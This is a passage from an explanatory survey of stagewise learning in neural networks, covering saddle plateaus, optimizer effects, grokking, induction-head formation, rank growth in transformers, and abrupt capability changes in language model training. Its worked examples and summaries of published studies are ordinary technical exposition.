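Suppose the correct multiplier is 2. At a = b = c = 0, the slope of the loss is −1 for every weight, so the loss starts falling at once. The saddle is now at a = b = c = −1, away from the starting point.

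If the connection skips two weights instead, the block multiplies its input by 1 + ab. With the same target, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, as in the two-weight example without a skip connection, so small initial weights still produce a plateau. But the skip connections remove most of the extra plateau time that comes with depth. Twenty such blocks in a row contain forty weights, but their plateau lasts no longer than that of one block, because each block can start learning without the others.

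This may explain why the ResNet-50 experiments showed steps despite the skip connections. The Barlow Twins loss used in those experiments was another possible source of saddles, since it produces one at zero even for a single linear layer. Atanasov and colleagues also saw steps at large γ in vision transformers, which have skip connections too.

There is less evidence on normalization layers. These layers rescale activations to a standard size, so shrinking the weights before them need not shrink the output. In principle, this rescaling could remove a plateau caused by small weights. It would not help a neuron whose weights point in the wrong direction, because rescaling does not change their direction.

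These experiments don't test either idea cleanly. Simon and colleagues removed a normalization operation from Barlow Twins but also changed several other settings. Atanasov and colleagues trained vision transformers without layer normalization and found a sharp upper limit on the learning rate. That result concerns training stability and doesn't show whether normalization changes the number or timing of steps.

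### Optimizers that ignore the size of the gradient

Most of the theory assumes plain gradient descent, but large models are usually trained with Adam or similar methods. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradient. Atanasov and colleagues analyze a simpler related method, sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount η in whichever direction lowers the loss.

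Near a saddle, plain gradient descent is slow because the gradient is small, and sign descent ignores its size. In the two- and three-weight examples with η = 0.001, direct calculation gives the following number of steps until the product of the weights reaches one half:

| Weights and starting value | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Two, from 0.01 | 4,600 | 700 |
| Two, from 0.0001 | 9,200 | 710 |
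| Three, from 0.01 | 99,000 | 780 |
| Three, from 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | 790 |

Under sign descent, the starting value and the number of layers hardly matter. Atanasov and colleagues conclude from a one-weight model that sign descent and Adam leave the first saddle almost immediately, and that silent alignment does not occur. They also trained convolutional networks with Adam over a grid of γ and learning rates. They reported which settings trained successfully, but did not count steps or track features.

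Some evidence suggests that the argument does not extend to every saddle. In an experiment on linear networks by Achour and colleagues, training with Adam usually still stalled near non-strict saddles. A model with one weight leaves out much of what can happen near these saddles, because it has no other weights to change the direction of its gradient.

Small-batch noise also affects how much Adam shortens plateaus. When the noise in a weight's gradient is much larger than the average gradient, Adam mostly divides by the size of the noise. The average update then depends on the ratio of the average gradient to the noise, which is tiny when a network has not yet learned a feature of high-dimensional data. Adam should therefore be better at shortening plateaus caused by small weights than those caused by weak correlations.

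Ignoring the size of the gradient could change the order of learning too. If two modes have strengths 3 and 1, and each has its own pair of weights starting at 0.01, gradient descent learns the stronger mode first. Under sign descent with η = 0.001, all the weights grow at the same speed, so the weaker mode is half learned after about 700 steps and the stronger one after about 1,200.

This reversal requires each weight to belong to a single mode. In an ordinary network, most weights contribute to several modes, and the strongest mode may still determine the signs of most gradients. The optimizer Muon does not depend on individual weights in this way, because it gives all directions of a weight matrix's update roughly equal size. In the aligned linear network, it would therefore produce the same reversal however the modes are spread across the weights. This prediction is calculated for an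 idealized network, and experiments comparing optimizers would have to track individual features to test it.

Raising the learning rate of plain gradient descent shortens the first plateau in proportion, as long as training remains stable. The early loss curve stays the same in Atanasov and colleagues' rescaled time. Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training and reducing it later also left the main scaling rules intact, though this test did not cover the steps themselves.

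### Sparse parity: progress before the drop

A plateau can also hide steady progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on sparse parity, where the label is the product of a few relevant ±1 bits among many irrelevant ones. The loss stayed near chance level for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The networks were progressing steadily during the plateau, although the loss curve alone could suggest a random search that eventually happened on the right bits.

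Barak and colleagues found that the gradient is larger on the weights for the relevant bits, those that determine the label, from the start of training. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has 51 inputs and weights that are all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of four of the input bits. Direct calculation gives an average gradient of size about 0.0011 on a relevant weight and 0.00007 on an irrelevant one, ignoring the neuron's output weight.

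On a single example, the gradient on each weight is −1, 0 or +1, so the noise is much larger than this difference. Averaging over about 400,000 examples reduces the noise to the size of the signal on a relevant weight. During that time, the relevant weights drift in a consistent direction, but the network's predictions remain close to chance.

To follow this drift, Barak and colleagues measured the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This progress measure rose during the plateau, well before the loss fell. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant, but they chose it after analyzing how gradient descent solves a task whose answer they already knew. In a network learning many things at once, this measure would not show which feature was forming.

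For the single-index target z³ − 3z, most of the growth in overlap comes near the end of the plateau, so tracking it gives less warning of the drop in loss.

The parity experiments show that the loss can drop suddenly after gradual changes in the weights. The plateau before the drop comes mainly from the weak correlation between the label and any one neuron. The experiments do not test for a sequence of saddles, because a single parity gives the network only one feature to find.

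### Modular addition: progress measures from a finished network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of all pairs for training and the rest for testing. The training loss fell early, but the test loss stayed high for thousands of passes through the data before dropping. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

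After training, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network performed the addition. Like the networks that Kunin and colleagues studied, it used waves, in this case at five main frequencies. They then went back to the saved checkpoints with two progress measures based on those frequencies:

- Restricted loss keeps only the part of the output that uses the five frequencies. It falls when the wave-based method begins to work on its own.
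- Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. It rises when the network comes to depend on the wave-based method instead of memorized answers.

Both measures changed well before the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built the wave-based method alongside the memorized answers, and finally removed the memorization. The sudden drop in test loss came mainly with the removal, after the wave-based method had formed.

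This plateau differs from those in saddle-to-saddle theories because it appears in the test loss after the training loss is already low. Training also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours the wave-based method over memorization, which needs larger weights. The experiment tracks how a computation grows and does not test whether training passes near saddles.

No one could have computed these two measures during the first run either, because they require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by studying the finished network. A different random start can lead to different frequencies. In Kunin and colleagues' version of modular addition, the input pattern determines the order of the frequencies in advance, so an observer could track each one from the first step.

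## Small transformers and circuits with several parts

A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out one computation in a network. If its parts are useless alone, training can stall for the same reason as in the three-weight example. If three parts have strengths a, b and c and the output is abc, the gradient on each part is proportional to the product of the other two strengths, so no part can grow quickly while the others are weak.

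Finishing some of the parts in advance shortens the wait. If every unfinished part starts at 0.01, direct calculation gives:

| Parts already finished | Time until the output is half its final value | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | Long plateau, then a drop |
| One | 4.6 | Short plateau, then a drop |
| Two | 0.7 | Exponential fall, no plateau |

With no parts finished, each weight has grown tenfold by time 90, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the output is only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2 percent. One therefore can't tell from a sudden drop in the loss whether the parts grew gradually during the plateau or each formed in a separate step. To tell these cases apart, one has to measure the parts, as researchers have done in small transformers.

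### Attention and the induction head

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each position. Its layers add information to these vectors. An attention head moves information between positions, using three weight matrices that turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position i with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and adds up the values in proportion to how well they match:

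output at i = Σ_j softmax(q_i · k_j) v_j

The softmax turns the matching scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

In-context learning is the ability to do a new task from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. An induction head does a simple version of this. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A two-layer circuit can predict "Lovelace" in five steps:

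1. In the first layer, a head at the position of "Lovelace" attends to the position before it.
2. This head copies "Ada" into the vector at "Lovelace".
3. In the second layer, another head takes its query from the current word, its keys from the copied previous words, and its values from the words themselves.
4. The query from the second "Ada" matches the key at "Lovelace", because "Ada" was copied there.
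5. The second head copies "Lovelace" to the output.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head, and the second-layer head is the induction head. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the induction head cannot find the right word without the information that the earlier head has moved. That information is also useless if no later head reads it. In ordinary text, though, knowing the previous word can improve predictions by itself. The previous-token head could then form early and help the rest of the circuit form sooner, much as the easier terms of a staircase function help a network learn the harder ones.

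Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced abrupt in-context learning in a minimal network made only of attention layers. The network also reproduced the known influence of data properties, such as a large vocabulary and very unequal word frequencies, on whether a network learns from context or memorizes answers in its weights. Reddy tracked the formation of the induction head with progress measures, which can show that changes happen together during training but not that one causes another.

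### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Aaditya Singh and colleagues, tested cause and effect by supplying finished parts of the circuit from the start of training. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. A two-layer, attention-only transformer had to give the matching label. The data had 50 kinds of character and five labels. Labels were assigned to characters at random in every sequence, so the network could not succeed by memorizing the pairings.

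The loss first settled on a plateau where the network was right half the time. The network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence instead of guessing among all five, but not to pick the correct one. Accuracy then rose to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues repeated the run while holding selected activations at the values a finished part would produce, which they call clamping. They kept only one head in the second layer for these runs.

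| Part supplied from the start | Training of the remaining parts |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar curve |
| Whole previous-token head | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Closer to an exponential |
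| Everything except copying | Smooth exponential |

They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer. Earlier explanations focused mostly on the first two. Which part causes a delay depends on the data. Adding kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, while adding labels slowed the copying but not the matching.

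These results do not show that any one part has to form first, or that the parts form gradually in an ordinary run. A part can grow smoothly when the others are already finished but rise abruptly when all of them have to grow together, as the weights do in the product abc. In the full run, the second-layer heads began attending to the correct label around the time the loss dropped.

The number of heads also does not reliably predict the number of steps. Several second-layer heads became induction heads. The strongest gave 98 percent accuracy on its own, and so did the others when Singh and colleagues switched the strongest off. A network with only one second-layer head could still learn the task, but more slowly.

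### One drop or several in linear attention

The product explanation accounts for the wait before a drop but not for the number of drops. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that this number can depend on how the attention weights are parametrized. The task is linear regression. Each sequence contains N pairs of x and y that follow the rule y = w · x, and a final input x_q whose y the network must predict. Every sequence has a new w, so the network must infer w from the pairs.

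Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Let β be the average of y times x over the pairs in the sequence. With suitable initial weights, the prediction is one of these sums over heads:

- merged key and query: Σ v_i βᵀU_i x_q
- separate key and query: Σ v_i (β · k_i)(q_i · x_q)

Here v_i is the head's value weight. In the merged version, a single matrix U_i replaces the key and query weights, a common simplification in theoretical papers. The separate version is closer to real transformers. With enough heads, the two versions can compute the same functions, but each head is a product of two trainable factors in the merged version and three in the separate one.

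The merged version is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one output, whose inputs are products of the entries of β and x_q. Such a network has no second saddle, so its loss stays on one plateau while the weights are near zero and then drops once, however many directions the inputs have.

With separate keys and queries, training can stall in many more places. The inputs have D principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found 2^D functions at which training can stall, one for each subset of these components. Training that starts from small weights visits only D + 1 of these functions, counting the final solution. It learns the components in decreasing order of variance, using a new head for each.

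Their main simulation had four components and 31 pairs per sequence. The loss starts at 1, and their formulas give the following values, which the simulated plateaus matched:

| Variance of the component | Loss after learning it | Learning time, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 16 |

While a head is small, its value weight v grows as dv/dt = λ²v², where λ is the variance of the component it is learning. For λ = 0.4, a starting value of 0.01 and long sequences, direct calculation gives a wait of about 600 time units. The head's contribution then rises from 10 to 90 percent of its final value in about 9 time units, so the steps are clearly discrete.

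On each plateau, the network performs the regression using only the components it has learned so far. Each of the four drops therefore adds a feature but extends the same method of prediction. Whether a drop counts as a new computation depends on whether a more complete version of an existing computation counts as new.

The number of drops also depends on the size of each head. In real transformers, a head has R pairs of key and query vectors, all sharing its value weights. In simulations with eight components, the loss had eight clear plateaus for R = 1, four for R = 2 and two for R = 4. Once a head's value weight has grown, it increases the gradient on all of that head's remaining pairs, so those pairs grow with little or no further delay. The number of heads times R usually equals D, so the theory predicts roughly one clear plateau per head, even though each head learns several components.

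Zhang, Singh and colleagues derived exactly the saddles where training stalls. Between saddles, they assumed a simple form for the weights, based on simulations and on calculations near the saddles. They also saw the contrast between one drop in the loss and several when they put the softmax back.

Other work suggests that the contrast depends on the data and the optimizer. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) found similar training dynamics for merged and separate weights when the number of training sequences was below D². *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyzed an idealized version of the Muon optimizer and found that linear attention learned all its heads at the same time. The separate steps therefore result partly from plain gradient descent.

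### Gradual rank increase

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, by Enric Boix-Adserà and colleagues, proves that transformers with softmax attention learn in a sequence of steps. The proof assumes that every attention weight matrix is diagonal and that only these weights are trained. The output then depends on them only through pairwise products, as in a diagonal linear network, although the rest of the transformer can be nonlinear.

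If the initial weights have size α, each stage consists of a plateau near a saddle, which lasts for a time proportional to log(1/α), followed by a much shorter drop in the loss. At most one new product becomes active in each stage, which raises the rank of one head's combined query–key matrix, or of its combined value–output matrix, by at most one.

The theorem also assumes that, during training, no two products become active at the same moment, the active weights settle at a strict local minimum of the loss with respect to those weights, and small disturbances don't change where they settle. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked the last two assumptions in simulations of a single attention head, where stages were already visible at α = 0.01. The weights can fail to settle under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, because it can make them grow forever.

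They then measured transformers that did not meet these conditions, including vision transformers trained on image collections and the language model GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia articles, all with Adam and cross-entropy. Ordinary initial weights already have high rank, so they examined only how the weights changed from their initial values. They measured the stable rank of this change, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images, smaller initial weights made the low rank and the incremental growth more pronounced.

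A gradual rise in stable rank does not confirm the discrete stages, because many directions growing together would also produce one. Stable rank rises smoothly even when directions grow one at a time. For example, when a second singular value has grown to half the size of the first, the stable rank has risen only from 1 to 1.25. The published curves also average over all the heads in a layer, which would blur any steps that happened at different times in different heads. The measurements of full transformers therefore support only a gradual increase in rank, and the evidence for discrete stages comes from the diagonal model.

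### Values before attention

The softmax can also affect which part of a head learns first. In linear attention, a head outputs almost nothing while its query and key weights are small. With a softmax, nearly equal scores produce nearly uniform attention, so the head takes a nearly even average of the values it can attend to. The value and output weights can start learning from this average, but the gradient on the query weights is still multiplied by the key, value and output weights. If each of the four matrices is replaced by a single weight of 0.01, the gradient is of order 0.01 on the value weight and 0.000001 on the query weight.

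Several theoretical papers find this order. In the simplified model of *Focus and Dilution* (2026), training starts from weights of size ε and passes one saddle after another. During the first stage, which lasts a time of order log(1/ε), the query and key weights stay at size ε while the other weights become approximately rank 1. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), the query and key matrices also stay small in the first phase, then grow and lose rank in a later one. In the one-layer model of *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), a feed-forward layer learns first and the value matrix second, while attention is still almost uniform.

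Uniform attention is especially unhelpful in a long sequence. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), by Zucchet and colleagues, uses a regression task in which a single token determines the answer. With 512 tokens and no repetition, training begins with a plateau. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant token makes up only 1/512 of what the head passes on. By direct calculation, this reduces the gradient on the value weights by the same factor.

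The task also allows two kinds of repetition, both common in natural language. In the first, the relevant token appears several times in a sequence. Four copies make the initial gradient on the value weights four times as large, which should make the drop come earlier. In the second, the same token is the relevant one in many different sequences, just as some people's biographies appear more often than others in training text. The network then trains on the same example many times and can learn from it before it can handle the rest. When an ability appears may therefore depend on how repetitive the data are, even if the network and the task stay the same.

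### Partial circuits on a plateau

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) examines what a network computes on each plateau. In the paper's task, the next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens through probabilities that change from sequence to sequence. A network can estimate these probabilities by finding earlier places where the same tokens occurred and counting what followed. Matching only the last token gives a bigram estimator, a statistical version of an induction head, and matching the last two gives a trigram estimator.

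The simplified transformer has two layers. Each first-layer head can fetch the token at a certain distance back, and the second layer compares the fetched tokens. Suppose the task is a trigram but the network has only built a bigram estimator. One first-layer head outputs zeros, and the second-layer weights that would use its output are also zero. Changing only the head or only those weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so both have zero gradient.

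The weights already in use receive almost no gradient either. They respond only to the previous token, and although the network still makes errors, with long sequences the errors average to zero for each value of that token. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient at each of these partial solutions vanishes as the sequence length and the size of the weights both go to infinity. They call the solutions near-stationary points because the gradient is only approximately zero in a finite network.

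The theorem explains why training would slow down at such a point, but it does not show whether training reaches that point or how it leaves. It also does not determine the order of the steps. Under further assumptions, an estimator that looks only at the second-to-last token is near-stationary too, so a network might learn the same two parts in the opposite order.

Varre and colleagues trained a network with two first-layer heads to learn trigrams over five tokens, using sequences of 32 tokens. The loss moved from plateau to plateau. At first, both heads attended equally to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau both attended to the previous token, and by the end one of them had switched to the token before that. Because the heads' attention changed along with the loss, the experiment is good evidence that the circuit formed in steps. However, they show the attention patterns only at selected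 points on the plateaus, so it is less certain how quickly the patterns changed.

### Gradual changes during a plateau

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer to fill in missing entries of a matrix and compared it before and after a sudden drop in the loss. After the drop, the network predicted the missing entries instead of copying its input, and its attention heads had acquired patterns suited to the task.

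In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) tracked attention throughout training. In their main task, the network receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The transformer had one layer, one head and no softmax, and it saw new examples at every step.

The share of attention on the positions needed for each answer rose from near zero to about 0.8, much more gradually than the accuracy. Between steps 50 and 150 it increased noticeably, although the loss barely fell. This is partly because of the task. Knowing only one of the two numbers still leaves 16 of the 17 possible sums, and direct calculation shows that it lowers the best possible loss on that answer by only about 2 percent.

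Two other changes could be detected without knowing the correct attention pattern. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of the outputs repeated their neighbour, and the hidden vectors at different output positions became almost parallel. Both effects weakened as attention improved, before the loss dropped. They might therefore help to recognize this kind of plateau, but they would not show which computation was forming.

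Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention. Multiplying it by 10 at the correct positions made the network learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed the drop. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights at their trained values, the remaining layers learned without a significant plateau. When they supplied a trained feed-forward layer instead, the plateau remained. Learning where to attend was therefore the main obstacle. The product abc is too simple a model for this network, because its parts are equal and finishing any one of them shortens the plateau by the same amount.

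### Which parts form gradually and which in steps

The studies differ in what they measured, and the same study can support more than one finding:

| Finding | Studies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole circuit starts to affect the loss suddenly | Singh and colleagues; Gopalani and Hu | Sudden drops in training runs; changing or supplying parts alters the wait |
| Parts form gradually | Gopalani and Hu | Attention measured during the plateau of an ordinary run |
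| Parts form gradually once the others are finished | Singh and colleagues | Clamped runs only |
| Parts form in their own steps | Zhang, Singh and colleagues; Varre and colleagues | Heads change from one plateau to the next |
| Parts form in their own steps, in theory | *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* | Proof for diagonal attention weights; full transformers show only a gradual rise in rank |

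## What is seen in the training of language models

Language model training doesn't usually start from tiny weights or use tasks with a few well-separated features, and the total loss usually falls smoothly. Researchers have still found abrupt changes in such runs. Most of their evidence is about whether these changes occur, and very little is about whether saddle points cause them.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

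Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats (the usual unit of a language model's loss) to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, and then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed while this difference was growing.

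The change was large enough to appear in the total loss as a bump, the only one in the curve, where the loss briefly fell more steeply than before or after. The loss was already falling before the bump, so this was not a plateau followed by a drop. The change took about as long as all the training before it. It counts as a discrete step mainly because no comparable change followed, even though it came only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training in the large models.

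The loss got worse on some tokens, which the average loss does not show. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the change, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form them. One-layer transformers then acquired in-context learning, which they normally barely show, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues warn that they measured these models at only 15 points in training, which makes it less surprising that two changes appeared to coincide.

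### Syntactic attention in masked language models

A masked language model learns to fill in words hidden from a text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained one such model, the 12-layer BERT-base, from three random starts. They measured how well its attention heads linked grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. They also tested whether the model gave higher scores to grammatical sentences than to nearly identical ungrammatical ones.

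In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Grammatical attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on the grammar test began to rise sharply later, while the loss was still falling. The single drop in the loss therefore included two changes, first in the model's internal structure and then in its ability.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

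| Treatment of grammatical attention | Loss on hidden words | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty stayed on throughout training, neither sharp rise clearly occurred, which is good evidence that the grammatical ability normally depends on this kind of attention. The loss instead fell sharply at around step 6,000, apparently because the model found another strategy. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty well after that point, grammatical attention never rose sharply as it usually does. A brief penalty helped slightly, but the benefit disappeared with longer training.

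This competition is hard to explain with the simplest saddle-to-saddle models, in which the modes don't interact. Chen and colleagues also estimated the number of dimensions the model's internal representations occupied. This number fell for most of training and rose only between the two sharp changes, whereas most saddle-to-saddle theories predict that effective width grows. Effective width is a different quantity, so the result neither contradicts nor supports those theories.

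### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes without deciding in advance which abilities to test. Their method has four steps:

1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves upward most strongly, and add it to a set of perpendicular directions.
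2. Between successive checkpoints, estimate how much of the change in each token's loss comes from movement along each direction. The main term is the slope of the token's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved.
3. Add up these changes, which gives each token a separate curve for each direction.
4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The prediction of a single token can depend on several skills learned at different times. Splitting the token's loss by direction might separate these skills, which the token's loss alone would not do.

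In the first test, a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured its loss every 20 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1, since at most 51 percent of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, 97 percent of the tokens in one group did.

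The average loss was flat from about step 1,000. In 35.5 percent of the groups, the curves on average bent most sharply after that point. The same was true of 3.1 percent of the groups based on randomly chosen directions and none of those based on ordinary loss. A late bend does not show that a group's learning was abrupt, because even a gradual curve has a sharpest bend.

The second model had 40 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps and measured every 200 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues kept 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some curves changed suddenly while the loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. Kangaslahti and colleagues give examples for English but don't report a share to compare with the 35.5 percent.

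These results show that a smooth loss can contain sharp changes along particular directions, but not that the model's predictions improved suddenly, because movement in other directions can offset or blur the change. Along one direction, two groups of tokens moved in opposite ways at the same time. The method is also unsuited to finding saddles, since it follows the directions of strongest upward curvature rather than those of downward curvature.

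### Following features and rank across checkpoints

Other researchers use saved checkpoints from openly available models. The Pythia models have checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Features found separately in different checkpoints are hard to match with each other, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fits a single set of features to several checkpoints. Researchers can then follow each feature's strength through training.

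He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied this idea to the readout, the matrix that converts a model's last hidden vector into scores for the next token. They used 32 checkpoints from each of four open models, OLMo-2-7B and the Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In Pythia, the readout reorganized between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, or roughly steps 500 to 1,600. Pythia has only one public checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, so these data can't show whether the change was abrupt within that window.

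He and colleagues also found that a model can encode an answer before it can express it. At step 1,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When they passed the hidden vector from that step through the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. In experiments with 31-million-parameter models, giving the readout a higher learning rate closed this gap sooner but hardly changed the final loss. A sudden improvement in a model's answers may therefore mark the point when the readout learned to use information that the rest of the model already had.

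Measuring rank seems closer to testing saddle-to-saddle theory, which often predicts that rank grows in steps. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracks how many directions the hidden vectors effectively occupy, using checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with at least 1 billion. It finds three broad phases throughout the layers. These phases are evidence of stagewise learning, but three is far too few for each to correspond to an individual feature.

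Rank is also an unreliable guide to how much a model has learned. Across 108 OLMo models, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the readout followed the training settings more closely than it followed performance. Some high-rank models performed poorly, and some low-rank models performed well.

The way researchers define a phase can also make its boundary look sharp. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters as they learn comparisons such as which of two countries is larger. At each of 26 checkpoints, a statistical analysis determines which strategy best explains the model's answers. Even if one strategy slowly replaces another, the strategy that best explains the answers changes at a single moment.

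### Jumps at different times in different runs

Repeating a run with a different random seed, which usually changes the initial weights and the order of the data, shows how predictable a jump is. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They recorded the probability the model gave to the correct next token on single prompts from four tasks, such as completing a repeated string.

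In the example runs plotted for all four tasks, this probability rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. The time of the jump varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete the string, while all ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. A rise within one 1,000-step interval is good evidence of a discrete step in learning if it comes after tens of thousands of training steps, but weak evidence if it comes in the first few thousand.

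Baherwani and colleagues then took the last checkpoint before each jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the computation must have been largely in place already. This resembles the product abc when two of the three parts are finished. However, they chose the heads that most increased the probability on the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that each of these heads was necessary.

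Even within one task and one training run, performance on different prompts jumped at different times. Average performance on a task can therefore improve gradually even when the model learns each example suddenly. The attention heads used for different prompts still overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

Other studies found more regular timing. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares three seeds in each of six training setups and finds that induction heads formed at nearly the same time whatever the seed. Batch size and text length predicted when they formed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds that the development curves for several kinds of text pattern were similar across four seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, reports that training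 was largely stable, with some exceptions.

These findings may be compatible. Induction heads help with repeated text of all kinds, so the data may largely determine when they form. Success on one unusual prompt may depend more on chance differences in the weights. Kunin and colleagues' theory allows for both cases, depending on the kind of neuron. But the studies also used different measures, and none tested this explanation.

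*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of training runs that differed only in their seeds. After an initial phase of nearly uniform predictions, the runs quickly became more alike, then quickly less alike, and then slowly began to converge again. The smaller models never completed this last phase. These are stages in how similar the runs are to each other, not in how many features any one run has.

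### Jumps that come from the metric

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics make abilities seem to emerge suddenly, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable improvement.

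Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability. Direct calculation gives:

| Probability of each token | Chance that the whole answer is right | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.01 |

Someone who counted only fully correct answers would see almost no ability at first and then a rapid rise, even though the model's prediction of each token had been improving all along.

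The argument was about jumps in ability between models of different sizes, which are different from jumps during one training run. Ability could jump with size even if every model learned gradually, as long as only the larger ones finished learning before training ended. Conversely, individual models could learn suddenly while average ability rose smoothly with size, because more of the runs succeeded at larger sizes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that did well and one that did badly, depending on the random seed. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

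Several replies use evidence from within training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores intermediate checkpoints on two collections of exam questions, using accuracy and two continuous measures. All three measures began to improve only after the model's training loss fell below a certain level. This shows that a threshold can remain when the metric changes, but it doesn't show that the improvement was quick, since a model's loss may take a long time to move past the threshold.

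The sharp changes that Chen and colleagues found remained when they used continuous measures. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found is in the loss itself, so a pass-or-fail score can't have caused it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small transformer's output jumped at the same time. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a jump in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out real steps during training.

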